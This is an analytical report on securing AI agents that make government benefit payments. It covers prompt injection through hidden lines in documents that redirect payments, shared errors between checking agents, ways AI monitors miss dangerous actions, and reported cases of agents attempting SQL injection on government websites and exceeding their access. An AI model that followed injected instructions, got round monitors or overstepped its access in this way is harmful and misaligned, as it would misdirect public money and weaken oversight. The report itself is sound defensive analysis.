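Governments also check payments against other records before releasing them. The US Treasury's Do Not Pay service compares payees with data on deaths, ineligible recipients and invalid bank accounts. The law requires agencies to use it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Centralizing Access to Data to Prevent Improper Payments*. Yet only 4% of federal programmes had completed the legal steps for access to all the service's databases in the 2024 financial year, according to testimony to Congress on the Treasury's behalf (Miskell, 2026, *Statement of Renata Miskell*). The Treasury expected to bring in all programmes by the end of the 2026 financial year.

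The Treasury has since added its own screening. By July 2026 it had checked 885 million payments worth about $2.77 trillion and sent back more than 4,900, worth about $99 million, because the payee was dead, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Successfully Implements New Safeguard to Stop Payments to Deceased Individuals*. That is about one payment in 180,000. Ordinary software suits this task because it can screen every payment, and nothing written in a letter can make it skip the check.

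The most useful check against a hijacked agent is confirming that the bank account belongs to the payee. The Treasury was still deploying this check in January. The *Pre-Payment Fraud Prevention and Treasury Data Access Act*, a 2026 bill that the U.S. House of Representatives has passed, would forbid officials to certify a payment until someone had confirmed that the account was open and belonged to the payee or the payee's valid designee. The check would stop the theft by tenancy agreement, unless the thief could also pass as the victim's designee. It would not stop the false refund or the split invoices, because in those cases the right company receives money it isn't owed.

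Matching also creates some risk. Miskell asked Congress to let Do Not Pay check tax records through yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person's income was at or below a given figure. Each answer reveals far less than the tax return would. But an agent that could repeat the question with different figures could find any income under a million dollars, to the nearest dollar, in 20 questions. The service would need to limit how often anyone can ask about the same person.

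### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016, hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank using payment orders that passed every technical check. Das and Spicer reconstructed the theft for Reuters. No AI was involved, but the case shows that a payment order can be authenticated and still be fraudulent.

The hackers had obtained an operator's credentials for SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international transfers. On Thursday 4 February they sent 35 orders totalling $951 million to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh Bank keeps an account. The orders lacked the names of the banks that were to pass the money on, so the New York Fed rejected all 35. The hackers corrected the format and sent them again, and five went through automatically.

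| Orders | Amount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About $850 million | The New York Fed held them for review and never paid |
| 1 | $20 million | The money went towards Sri Lanka and came back |
| 4 | $81 million | The money reached accounts in the Philippines under false names, then casinos |

People stopped most of the money, but largely by luck. *The New York Fed Came This Close* (Bentley, 2016) reports that the Fed held the 30 orders to check them against US sanctions and only later judged them potentially fraudulent. Das and Spicer traced the closer scrutiny to the word "Jupiter", which was in the address of the Philippine bank branch and was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under sanctions against Iran.

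The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared* reports that the $20 million came back because the payment order misspelled "foundation" as "fundation", which led Deutsche Bank and a Sri Lankan bank to contact Bangladesh Bank.

Fed staff were suspicious of 12 of the orders, partly because the payees were individuals, and asked Bangladesh Bank about them on the Thursday. It was almost four in the morning in Dhaka, at the start of the weekend, and the hackers had disabled the printer for incoming SWIFT messages. When officials in Dhaka discovered the theft on Saturday, they emailed an address that the Fed monitored only on weekdays.

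A simple count of past payment orders could have raised the alarm sooner. In the eight months to January, Bangladesh Bank had sent 285 orders, fewer than two per working day, and none of them paid an individual. But the Fed usually checked for odd patterns a day after a payment request. About $15 million of the stolen money has since been returned, and $66.4 million is still missing. In November 2026, the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24 reported that police had missed the deadline for their investigation report for the hundredth time.

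SWIFT's authentication showed that the thieves' payment orders came from Bangladesh Bank's system, but it could not show that anyone at the bank wanted the payments. Signatures on messages between agents have the same limit. The Fed also sent its questions about the orders through the system the thieves controlled. A benefits office would repeat this mistake if it confirmed a new bank account by replying to the email that requested it.

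The Fed's software rejected 35 incomplete orders. An agent instructed to get payments out on time might have done worse by looking up the missing banks and filling them in. Unusual volume would also be harder to notice in the benefits office, where 35 bad payments would be a tiny share of 40,000. The office would do better to look for other patterns, such as many claimants changing to the same account.

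### Do two agents count as two people?

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. They advise giving agents separate roles, such as reading and acting, so that the separation of duties that now applies to officials would also apply to agents.

Suppose two agents check every payment and each misses 5% of the bad ones. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. If they always miss the same payments, the second agent adds nothing and the figure stays at 5%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact formula for the cases in between:

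both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between the mistakes. The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance. The second is the extra overlap that arises because the same payments tend to fool both agents. With 5% for both miss rates, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation | Both miss | Bad payments that get through, per 10,000 |
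|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 25 |
| 0.25 | 1.4% | 144 |
| 0.42 | 2.2% | 225 |
| 1 | 5% | 500 |

The two middle rows use correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured. They had 15 open-weight models judge whether statements were true, then compared the models' written answers and readings of their internal activity. The average correlation ranged from 0.25 to 0.42, depending on the method and on whether the two models came from the same family. If payment checks behave similarly, adding a second agent cuts losses by more than half, but six to nine times as many bad payments get through as would if the two agents' errors were independent.

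Larger panels have the same weakness. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI judges on about 1,000 items and found that the panel provided about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

There is only weak evidence that buying the two agents from different companies reduces joint misses. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' comparisons, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose slightly. However, those models made mistakes far more than 5% of the time, so chance overlap accounted for about half of the false statements that both accepted. Correlation matters more at a 5% miss rate, where the formula gives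 a reduction in joint misses from 2.0% to 1.5% for the same drop in correlation. The gain may be smaller with better models, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes.

An office can measure part of the overlap between two checkers' errors without knowing which payments were bad. Gorbett and colleagues gave each model two opposite statements separately. An office could similarly ask a checker whether an account belongs to the claimant and, separately, whether it belongs to someone else. A checker that says yes to both must be wrong about one. If both checkers say yes to both questions about the same payment, they share a mistake, so counting these cases gives a minimum for the overlap. In the models' written answers, the method caught between 30% and 78% of shared errors. It misses errors when a checker's two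 answers are consistent, as they probably would be if a good forgery had fooled it.

None of these experiments included an attacker, who would look for wording that fools both agents. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks that had beaten the most resistant model also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. If the first checker misses 5% of attacks and the second misses 44% to 81% of those, between 2.2% and 4.1% of all attacks get past both. If the checkers are two copies of one model reading the same letter, close to 5% could get past both.

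A single malicious letter may be enough to make two agents approve a fraudulent payment. A thief who bribes one of two officials still has to bribe or deceive the other, who has a separate job and reputation to lose. Officials are not fully independent either, because they may accept the same forged payslip, and the second may sign because the first already has.

The second check is therefore more useful if it uses different evidence, such as the register of bank accounts. This check will also make mistakes, for instance when an entry is out of date, but the thief's wording can't cause them. If it misses 5% of bad payments for unrelated reasons, the 0.25% figure becomes plausible.

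Approval by several agents is a reasonable extra safeguard, but the agencies' recommendation does not require the agents to use different models or evidence, so an office could count three copies of one model as three approvals. The same guidance tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which seems inconsistent with having rules for moderate and high stakes.

Moderate stakes are also hard to identify. A £600 housing payment is small for the office, but a claimant who doesn't receive it could lose her home, and a thief can repeat the theft. If the office received 40 bad claims a day, one agent with a 5% miss rate would pay two of them daily. Two agents with independent errors would pay one every ten days, and two whose errors had a correlation of 0.25 would pay one roughly every two days. The office should base its limits on what an attacker could take in a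 week as well as on the size of each payment.

### Official work on agents in public finance

Most official work on AI in public finance concerns tools that classify or forecast. The OECD describes AI in this field as a continuation of earlier technology so far. Brazil's treasury, one of the examples in the OECD's *AI in Government*, uses AI to classify spending and has cut the work from 1,000 hours to 8. A wrong category distorts a report but doesn't send money to anyone. The OECD expects AI that recommends actions to have larger effects, and warns that such AI may shift accountability.

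The International Monetary Fund has dealt with agents more directly in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), which examines payment systems in general. Davidovic and Tourpe are mainly concerned that agents work with probabilities, while payment systems need the same input to produce the same result every time, according to Central Banking's *Regulators must adapt to monitor AI risks in payments*. They still regard adoption as experimental, according to Payment Expert (2026). A radical overhaul of government systems will probably take 10 to 20 years, according to a separate IMF note on public finance reported in Global Government Forum's *Emerging tech's potential for public financial management examined in IMF paper*, while the Emirates has given itself two years to overhaul half its government.

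The US Treasury's Office of Inspector General audited the payment systems that such agents would use and found their controls generally adequate, but also found weaknesses (*Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate*, June 2026). Because most federal bodies pay through these systems, they have the strengths and weaknesses of any shared platform.

No theft of public money through a government's own agent appears to be on record. The closest published scenario, in RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, is hypothetical and concerns a small business. The business's agent pays invoices below £1,000, and hidden text in one invoice supplies new bank details. It is unclear whether British rules would make the bank refund the loss, because the business authorised the agent to pay, and the rules on scams were written for cases in which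 a fraudster deceives a person. Those rules cover only consumers, charities and very small firms, so a benefits office would probably bear the loss of a diverted payment and still owe the claimant the money.

No thefts have been recorded, but this is weak evidence of safety because few governments let agents make payments and a successful theft might look like an ordinary payment. The closest incident involved an agent from outside government and did not involve money. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare statistics service after the company asked it for figures on Australia's spending on medicines. OpenAI says it took 54 days to notice (Stone, 2026, *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*).

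## Human monitoring when actions outpace review

Officials can require an agent to get their approval before it acts, supervise it while it works and interrupt it if necessary, or audit the record later and correct what went wrong. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners treat approval, supervision and audit as separate controls, and warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

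In the benefits office, approval could stop a payment to a thief before any money moved. Supervision would probably come too late for the first payment but could prevent later ones. Audit happens after the payments, but it can identify the victims and show how the thief got in.

These are easy to confuse. An official who has ten seconds to object before each payment goes out is supervising, not approving, because the payment goes out even if she is looking elsewhere. An official who signs a list of 500 payments every morning does approve them, since none goes out without her signature, but if she signs after five minutes, she can't have checked them.

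### The cost of reviewing everything

The office's agents make 480,000 tool calls a day. An official who needs two minutes to check each call can check 240 in an eight-hour day, a number the agents make in 43 seconds. Checking every call would take 2,000 officials, before allowing for breaks, weekends or holidays. Two minutes is also optimistic for a call that depends on a twenty-page tenancy agreement.

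A random sample of 1% needs only 20 reviewers. But each bad call then has a 99% chance of staying out of the sample. If *n* bad calls occur, the chance that the reviewers examine at least one of them is:

1 − 0.99^*n*

The chance that the office has reviewed at least one bad call doesn't reach 95% until there have been 299 of them. A thief who gets two false payments a day could continue for about five months before the office was that likely to have looked at one.

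Random samples are much better at finding common faults than at finding thefts, which are rarer and which the thief tries to disguise. If the intake agent misread the rent on one claim in 50, the day's sample would contain several examples, and the office could fix the fault within the week.

### How approval weakens with volume

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, or to stop looking for problems because a machine is already monitoring for them. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people monitor a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually but not always right. Those with the aid did worse, missing events it did not flag and following its advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it.

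*Automation bias: a systematic review* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) pooled results from healthcare and found that wrong advice from a computer raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This moderate effect came from clinicians dealing with one patient at a time.

Bad cases are also rare, which makes them harder for a payment reviewer to catch. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search images for a target. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Bad calls in the benefits office would be far rarer than that.

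In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. The policies can also do harm, because an official's presence makes a faulty algorithm seem safe to adopt, and the official then takes the blame for its mistakes. Green would require agencies to show that a form of oversight works before they rely on it. The algorithms mostly advised officials on single cases, so overseeing an agent that asks for approval hundreds of times a day should be harder.

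The most detailed figures on approving agents' requests come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default used to ask its user before running a command. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). High approval rates alone are weak evidence of careless review, since most of the requests were probably safe.

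Anthropic ran a trial with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one ordinary request on the tester's screen with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An official in the benefits office who reviewed one request every two minutes would reach her fiftieth in about 100 minutes.

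There are reasons to discount these numbers. Anthropic was making a case for replacing the requests with an automated check, and the testers were working in an artificial environment where they had little to lose. An official who is personally liable for a payment would presumably take more care. But even an official who caught bad calls three times as often as the testers would miss more than half. And if the 20 reviewers of the 1% sample did only as well as the testers, the agents would have to make about 2,200 bad calls before the office had a 95% chance of catching one.

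By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about system commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study, in which new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users gave it more freedom but didn't intervene much more often.

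More encouragingly, Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the whole plans Claude Code presented for approval, against 3% of requests about single actions. Plans are easier to disagree with because a single command often makes sense only in context. The benefits office would probably get better decisions by showing an official one complete claim, with the evidence for each figure, than by asking her to approve its twelve tool calls separately.

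### The 200,000 requests to the US Education Department

On 17 June 2026, AI agents run from outside the government sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Education Department website that publishes civil rights statistics about schools.

Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, reconstructed the agents' activity from the records of Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive through which the agents sent their requests. The agents were apparently trying to answer a question from a public test of web research: which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of pupils reported as victims of racial harassment? Nobody seems to have asked them to hack anything, but after trying odd values in one field of the site's address for 40 seconds, they attempted a basic SQL injection, which failed.

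More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and the researchers believe the agents came from OpenAI. The company said it was reviewing their report, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026).

The researchers told the department on 25 September, 100 days after the event. A spokesperson replied that the department's "system operations reviews" had found no evidence of impact on its website or databases. The spokesperson didn't say when those reviews took place, and it is not publicly known whether anyone at the department noticed the requests in June. Someone may have seen the traffic, found that the attack had failed and reasonably taken no further action, or the department may have first learned about it from the researchers.

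Human review would not have worked. One person checking 200,000 requests at two minutes each would need 833 working days, and a 1% sample would have had a 1% chance of including any particular request. Ordinary software could have raised an alarm by counting requests per hour or looking for well-known signs of SQL injection. Tracing the source would have been harder, because requests sent through an archive would probably appear in the department's records as coming from the archive.

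A company running AI agents may know no more about what they are doing than the operators of the sites they visit. Elliott and Huo (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge*, reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed sites at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commerce Department in unauthorised ways over the summer. Both agencies said no private data was exposed.

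A smaller case in Canada was easier to overlook. On 28 May and 9 June, agents sent 899 requests to the search service of the national library and archives, apparently looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen contained attacks. Cable and colleagues don't confidently attribute these to OpenAI. According to Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026), Canada saw no indication that its systems were compromised. Monitoring traffic volume would probably not have flagged 899 requests over two days, and a 1% sample of the requests would have had about a 12% chance of including any of the thirteen attacks.

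### Choosing what to review

An office may not need to review all 480,000 tool calls. Eight of the twelve calls on each claim only fetch or look up information. The other four save facts, record the entitlement, order the payment and send the notice. Some of these calls matter much more than others, and an office can divide its reviewers' time accordingly.

| What officials review | Number a day | Reviewers at two minutes each |
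|---|---|---|
| Every tool call | 480,000 | 2,000 |
| Calls that save, pay or send something | 160,000 | 667 |
| Payment orders | 40,000 | 167 |
| A random 1% of calls | 4,800 | 20 |
| Changes of bank account, if one claim in 100 has one | 400 | 2 |

A change of account is the action a thief most needs, and two minutes is too short to check one if the official has to phone the claimant. At 15 minutes each, the office would need 13 people for these checks, which is still less than 1% of the staff needed for full review.

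The reply is therefore largely right, but sorting the actions becomes the hard part. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that organisations classify actions by likely impact, probability and how easily someone could reverse them. They also say that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. If an agent could decide, it might read a letter that describes a change of account as a minor correction and make the change without approval.

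Sorting also lets a thief target the calls that nobody reviews. A hidden line that raises the rent from £600 to £900 changes no bank account, so it would pass without review. If the office drew its random sample only from the calls that officials don't otherwise see, it could at least estimate how often such errors occur. It could also send the riskiest of these calls to a person, such as those with a rent far above the average for the street.

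The eight calls that change nothing need some review too, because six of them query registers and could expose someone's address.

### Hold windows

A hold window is a fixed wait before an agent's order takes effect, during which the office can cancel it. How much harm it prevents depends on the detection delay, which is the time from a harmful action until a person or system notices it and stops the agent.

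Suppose an attack produces bad payments at a steady rate. When the office discovers it, the payments still on hold can be cancelled, and the rest have gone. The loss is:

loss = rate × value × max(0, detection delay − hold window)

The "max" means that the loss is zero if the hold is longer than the delay. If an agent makes five bad payments of £500 each minute and the delay is four hours, the office loses £600,000 over 1,200 payments without a hold, and nothing with a 24-hour hold.

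| Hold window | Loss if noticed after 4 hours | Loss if noticed after 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | £600,000 | £10.8 million |
| 1 hour | £450,000 | £10.65 million |
| 4 hours | £0 | £10.2 million |
| 24 hours | £0 | £7.2 million |

The zeros hold only if the office can tell which payments to cancel. In four hours it orders about 6,700 payments, and 5,500 of them go to honest claimants. Checking them all at two minutes each takes 222 hours. With a 24-hour hold, the first payments are due for release 20 hours after the discovery, so about a dozen officials would have to be checking at once. Otherwise the office has to extend the hold for everyone or let some of the thefts through. If the records show where each account number came from, as they would under CaMeL, software could clear the payments whose numbers came from a trusted source, leaving officials to check only the rest.

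A hold does little against a slow theft. If a thief steals two £500 payments a day and the office notices after 30 days, it loses £30,000 without a hold and £29,000 with one. The attack in the table is noticeable because it makes up nearly a fifth of all payments, but a careful thief would take less each day and go unnoticed for longer.

Holding a payment helps only if someone checks it during the hold. The New York Fed's hold on most of the Bangladesh Bank orders worked because people then looked at them. The victim of a diverted payment is the person most likely to notice, but she normally finds out when the money fails to arrive, after the bank has settled the payment. If the office texts the number already on file as soon as someone changes her account, she can object while the payment is still on hold.

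The payment system has to enforce the hold itself. If the agent can skip the wait by marking a payment as urgent, the thief will write in the letter that the case is urgent to get the agent to do so.

### Limits, stops and the Knight Capital failure

A rate limit restricts how many actions an agent can take in a given period, and a value cap restricts how much money it can move. Both work even if nobody has noticed the attack. Suppose the payment system releases at most ten payments an hour to accounts changed in the past month. If the attack in the table relied on changed accounts, the attacker could take only £5,000 an hour, or £20,000 before the office noticed, even without a hold.

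Limits must be high enough for legitimate payments to go through. With 400 account changes a day, the office would need to release about 17 payments to changed accounts an hour on average, so a limit of ten an hour would create a permanent queue. A limit of 30 an hour would clear the queue on most days, but would let a thief take £60,000 in four hours if no legitimate payments used any of the limit. A cap on each payment is not enough on its own, because a thief can split a large sum into smaller payments, so the office also needs a cap on the daily total.

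An automatic stop halts an agent when a count or pattern crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person. In Claude Code, for example, the agent stops and hands over to the user if an automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, the program ends. A benefits office could stop payments as soon as three unrelated claimants switched their payments to the same account.

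When a monitoring system raises an alarm but doesn't stop the agent, whoever receives the alarm must decide whether to stop it. In a follow-up letter to OpenAI, the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, wrote that the company's agents first got past its internet boundary on 26 May 2026. According to the letter, OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and both times the company let the tests continue. The letter is a critic's summary of published reports, but if it is accurate, the monitoring detected the problem and the failure was in how the company responded.

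Stock markets had a similar problem, and in 2010 the SEC adopted the market-access rule for brokers who send orders to US exchanges. Brokers must have controls that reject an order before it reaches the exchange if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size looks like a mistake. The broker must control these limits directly and can't leave them to the customer whose orders they restrict.

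The failure of Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, shows why such controls matter. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, technicians installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth, which still held old code. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, incoming orders triggered the old code. In 45 minutes, the system sent more than 4 million orders to the market while processing 212 customer orders, and Knight lost over $460 million.

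No AI or attacker was involved, but the order describes failures that an office with agents could repeat:

- Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Nobody had designed these as alerts, and staff did not act on them.
- The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million. Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could stop trading.
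- While trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked. The old code then started running on those servers too.

The market-access rule already required Knight to have limits, but that legal duty was not enough to make them work, and Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule. An office should test its stops by triggering them, and its staff should practise what to disconnect. Cancelling the agent's keys is safer than instructing it to stop, because the cancellation takes effect whatever the model does next.

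Unlike Knight, the benefits office can use holds as well as limits and stops. A broker can't hold a customer's order for a day because the price would change, but a £500 housing payment is still worth £500 tomorrow.

Stopping an agent can also do damage. If the payment agent stops for an hour, nearly 1,700 claimants wait for their money. Someone who learned what triggers the stop could set it off on purpose, for example by submitting a few claims that share an account. A better stop would suspend only payments to recently changed accounts.

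### AI monitors

Software can count payments, but it can't easily judge whether an unusual action makes sense. An AI monitor is a model that examines another agent's proposed actions at the agent's speed and blocks those that look dangerous. In Anthropic's trial, the monitor blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The monitor's performance did not change with the length of the session.

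Claude Code's monitor works in two stages. A fast check gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower check reasons about the action and makes the final decision. In the version Anthropic first described, the fast check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by the company's employees. Adding the slower check reduced this to 0.4%, but the complete system missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic later strengthened the monitor after the safety company Apollo Research attacked it, and the miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

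The benefits office could manage a false alarm rate of 0.4% only if the monitor checked a small part of the work. If 40 payment orders a day are bad and the monitor catches 83% of them, it catches about 33.

| What the monitor checks | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| All 480,000 tool calls | 1,920 | 1.7% |
| The 40,000 payment orders | 160 | 17% |

In the first case, eight officials would spend their day checking alarms, about one in 59 of them real, and would soon expect every alarm to be false. In the second, one official could handle the alarms, and about one in six would signal a real theft. These rates come from coding, so the office would have to measure its own.

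Anthropic studied the misses and found that the monitor had usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the action was permitted. For example, a user had said to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the monitor treated this as permission for a force-push, a command that overwrites the code's saved history. The thief would exploit the same weakness with the letter claiming that an official has already confirmed an account.

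Anthropic reduces the risk by showing the monitor only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The monitor never reads the documents or the agent's explanations, so neither can influence its decision, but it also can't see where a value came from. A monitor in the benefits office would see a new account number but couldn't tell whether it came from the claimant or from a line hidden in a document, so ordinary software would have to attach the source.

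Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the monitor. This agrees with the trial but is only suggestive, because users had chosen the mode themselves and another model graded the harm. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A monitor built on a model like the agent's own may also share the agent's mistakes, as two checking agents share each other's.

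### What logs can and cannot show

Audits depend on a log of what the agents did. A useful entry for a payment includes the claim, the permit, the amount, the account number and the source of each. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend recording which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved. They also recommend denying agents write access to the logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete a log.

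More logging doesn't always make an audit easier. If the office saved 5,000 words of context with each tool call, it would add 2.4 billion words a day to its logs. The six agencies note that such logs are often repetitive and loosely structured, so important entries are hard to find. Software can search them quickly, but someone has to know what to search for. Logs are therefore much more useful after someone discovers the first theft, because the office can then search for every other claim with the same account number or the same odd sentence.

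Some actions never reach the log. A supplier's tool may do part of its work on the supplier's own systems, which the office does not monitor. An investigator also cannot always repeat an event to find its cause, because a model can act differently when it receives the same text twice.

An office also has to keep its logs long enough to investigate incidents that are reported late. The Education Department heard about the June requests 100 days later, so it could check its own records only if it had kept them that long. An office that deletes its logs after 30 days couldn't investigate a theft that a claimant reports after two months. But a log containing claimants' letters is a second copy of their private information, and keeping it longer increases the amount a thief could steal. The office could keep the short entries for years and the full text for a few months, with tighter access than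 the case files have.

### Disclosed data cannot be recalled

The office can cancel a payment on hold, and a bank can sometimes return one that has settled. Once someone has copied a record, however, the office can't find or delete every copy, even if it changes its passwords and cancels the agent's key. A claimant can close a bank account to limit the harm, but she can't change her date of birth or medical history. If a violent former partner has learned her address, she may have to move.

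The loss formula therefore works differently for data. The records agent makes 240,000 register queries a day. If an attacker takes control of it and the office notices after four hours, the agent could have made 40,000 queries at its normal speed, enough to cover about 6,700 claims. If it has been sending out the results as it goes, stopping it protects only the records it hasn't yet reached.

A hold can help only before the data leaves the office. The office could hold notices to claimants for a few hours while software checks that each contains only that claimant's details. This delay matters little for a letter that will spend two days in the post. The office could hold emails to new addresses in the same way. But the office can't hold the answers to register queries, because the agent needs them to continue with the claim.

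Data has to be protected earlier, by task permits that limit what the agent can read and by blocks on where it can send that data. A rate limit protects data less well than it protects payments, because a single record can be enough to do serious harm.

### What delay costs claimants

Any safeguard that delays theft can also delay payments to honest claimants. If the office's 40,000 daily payments average £500, a 24-hour hold on all of them keeps £20 million from claimants at any given time. The office can avoid most of this delay for regular payments by ordering them a day early, since it knows their due dates in advance.

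It can't do so for a first payment, a correction or an emergency. These often go to the people with the least money. If a claimant's benefit was stopped by mistake and restored on a Friday, a 24-hour hold that counts only working days would leave her without it until Monday. She may have to borrow at high interest or miss her rent, and the office won't compensate her for either.

The hold can instead depend on the risk. A payment to an account that has received the claimant's benefit for a year could go out at once, while a payment to a new account waits a day. That would delay about 400 people a day instead of 40,000. For claimants in urgent need, the office could release up to £100 immediately and hold the rest. Thieves would try to use this route, but if the payment system allowed only 200 such payments a day, they could take at most £20,000 a day.

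False alarms cause delays that are harder to predict. A monitor that wrongly stopped 160 payments a day would affect nearly 5,000 people a month. It might stop some groups, such as people who frequently move house or share an account with a relative, more often than others. An official should clear these cases the same day, and claimants should have a phone number that reaches someone who can release the money. The office should record how long honest claimants wait and how much thieves take, so that managers can tell when a hold or limit does more harm than good.

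## What governments have told their own agencies to do

The most specific official advice on AI agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The Australian Cyber Security Centre published it with the US agencies CISA and NSA and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, which together represent all five countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. NSA (2026) announced the release on 30 April. No organisation has to follow the guidance, and in a disclaimer the publishers call it general material and accept no liability for losses.

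The rules that do bind public bodies mostly deal with AI in general, and few of them cover prompt injection or messages between agents.

### Five groups of risk

The six agencies sort the risks of agents into five groups:

- **Privilege risks.** An agent has more access than its job needs, or an attacker takes over its identity.
- **Design and configuration risks.** An organisation sets the system up badly, for instance by failing to separate one agent's environment from another's.
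- **Behaviour risks.** An agent does something its developers did not intend. One that has to maximise a system's running time might switch off security updates to avoid restarts. The agencies also put prompt injection in this group.
- **Structural risks.** A fault spreads because agents and tools depend on one another. In the agencies' example, a small flaw makes agents keep replanning and handing each other vague tasks until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent results, which others accept as true.
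- **Accountability risks.** Nobody can establish afterwards which agent or design choice caused the harm.

The theft by tenancy agreement falls into several of the risk groups. The hidden line changes the intake agent's behaviour, the shared case file carries the false account number to the payment agent, and the log shows two agents doing their normal jobs. An office that assigned each group to a different team could easily miss how the steps fit together. The agencies recommend analysing the system as a whole and treating AI security as part of ordinary cyber security.

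### More than a hundred recommendations

The guidance contains more than 100 recommended practices, arranged by whether an organisation is designing, developing, deploying or operating agents. They are not ranked, which is a drawback for a small office that has the resources to adopt only ten.

The agencies recommend defending against prompt injection by checking all inputs, filtering out malicious instructions and having agents assess how far to trust each source. They claim only that input controls can "partially mitigate" common risks, which is consistent with how poorly filters have performed against adaptive attackers. For messages between agents, they recommend signed commands and integrity checks on task definitions, in addition to the measures already described, such as mutual TLS. They also advise confirming critical facts against several sources.

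They are strictest about human approval, which agents should have before any high-impact action. Examples include deleting critical records and "network egress", which means sending data out of the organisation's network. If the benefits office counted every payment as high-impact and every emailed notice as network egress, officials would have to approve 80,000 actions a day. At two minutes per action, that would take 333 people. The office would either define the terms more narrowly or approve actions without reading them.

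Some of the advice takes much less effort to follow. Before using an agent for a repetitive task, an organisation should consider simplifying the task or dropping it. If it does use an agent, it should widen the agent's access in stages and withdraw access when tests go badly.

### Which government work is low-risk and non-sensitive

The six agencies write that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They define neither term. A reasonable interpretation is that "low-risk" concerns the harm if the task goes wrong, and "non-sensitive" concerns the information and systems involved. A task has to meet both conditions:

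- **Telling visitors which form they need** probably meets both, if the agent has no access to personal files.
- **Summarising tax files for an official** changes no record, but the files are confidential.
- **Updating deadlines on a public website** involves no secrets, but a false date could make people miss an appeal.

On this reading, the benefits office could not use any of its three agents. The same reading would rule out agents for tax work, because returns are confidential, and for procurement, because bids contain commercial secrets and a corrupted approval can lose a lot of money. The agencies' main example of an agent with too much access is one that approves purchases.

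The guidance is less strict in its conclusion, which advises organisations to deploy agents incrementally, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks". Until security practices and standards mature, they should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". This suggests the restriction is a starting point, which would explain why the same document has rules for high-stakes actions. But the agencies don't specify what evidence would show that practices and standards had matured, so a department that wants to give agents riskier tasks can decide for itself that they have.

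### The White House memoranda

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issues binding instructions on AI to US federal agencies. The main document is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which tells agencies to take a "forward-leaning and pro-innovation approach". It covers executive departments and independent regulators, but not AI in national security systems. It governs only the agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights that a claimant could use to challenge a decision.

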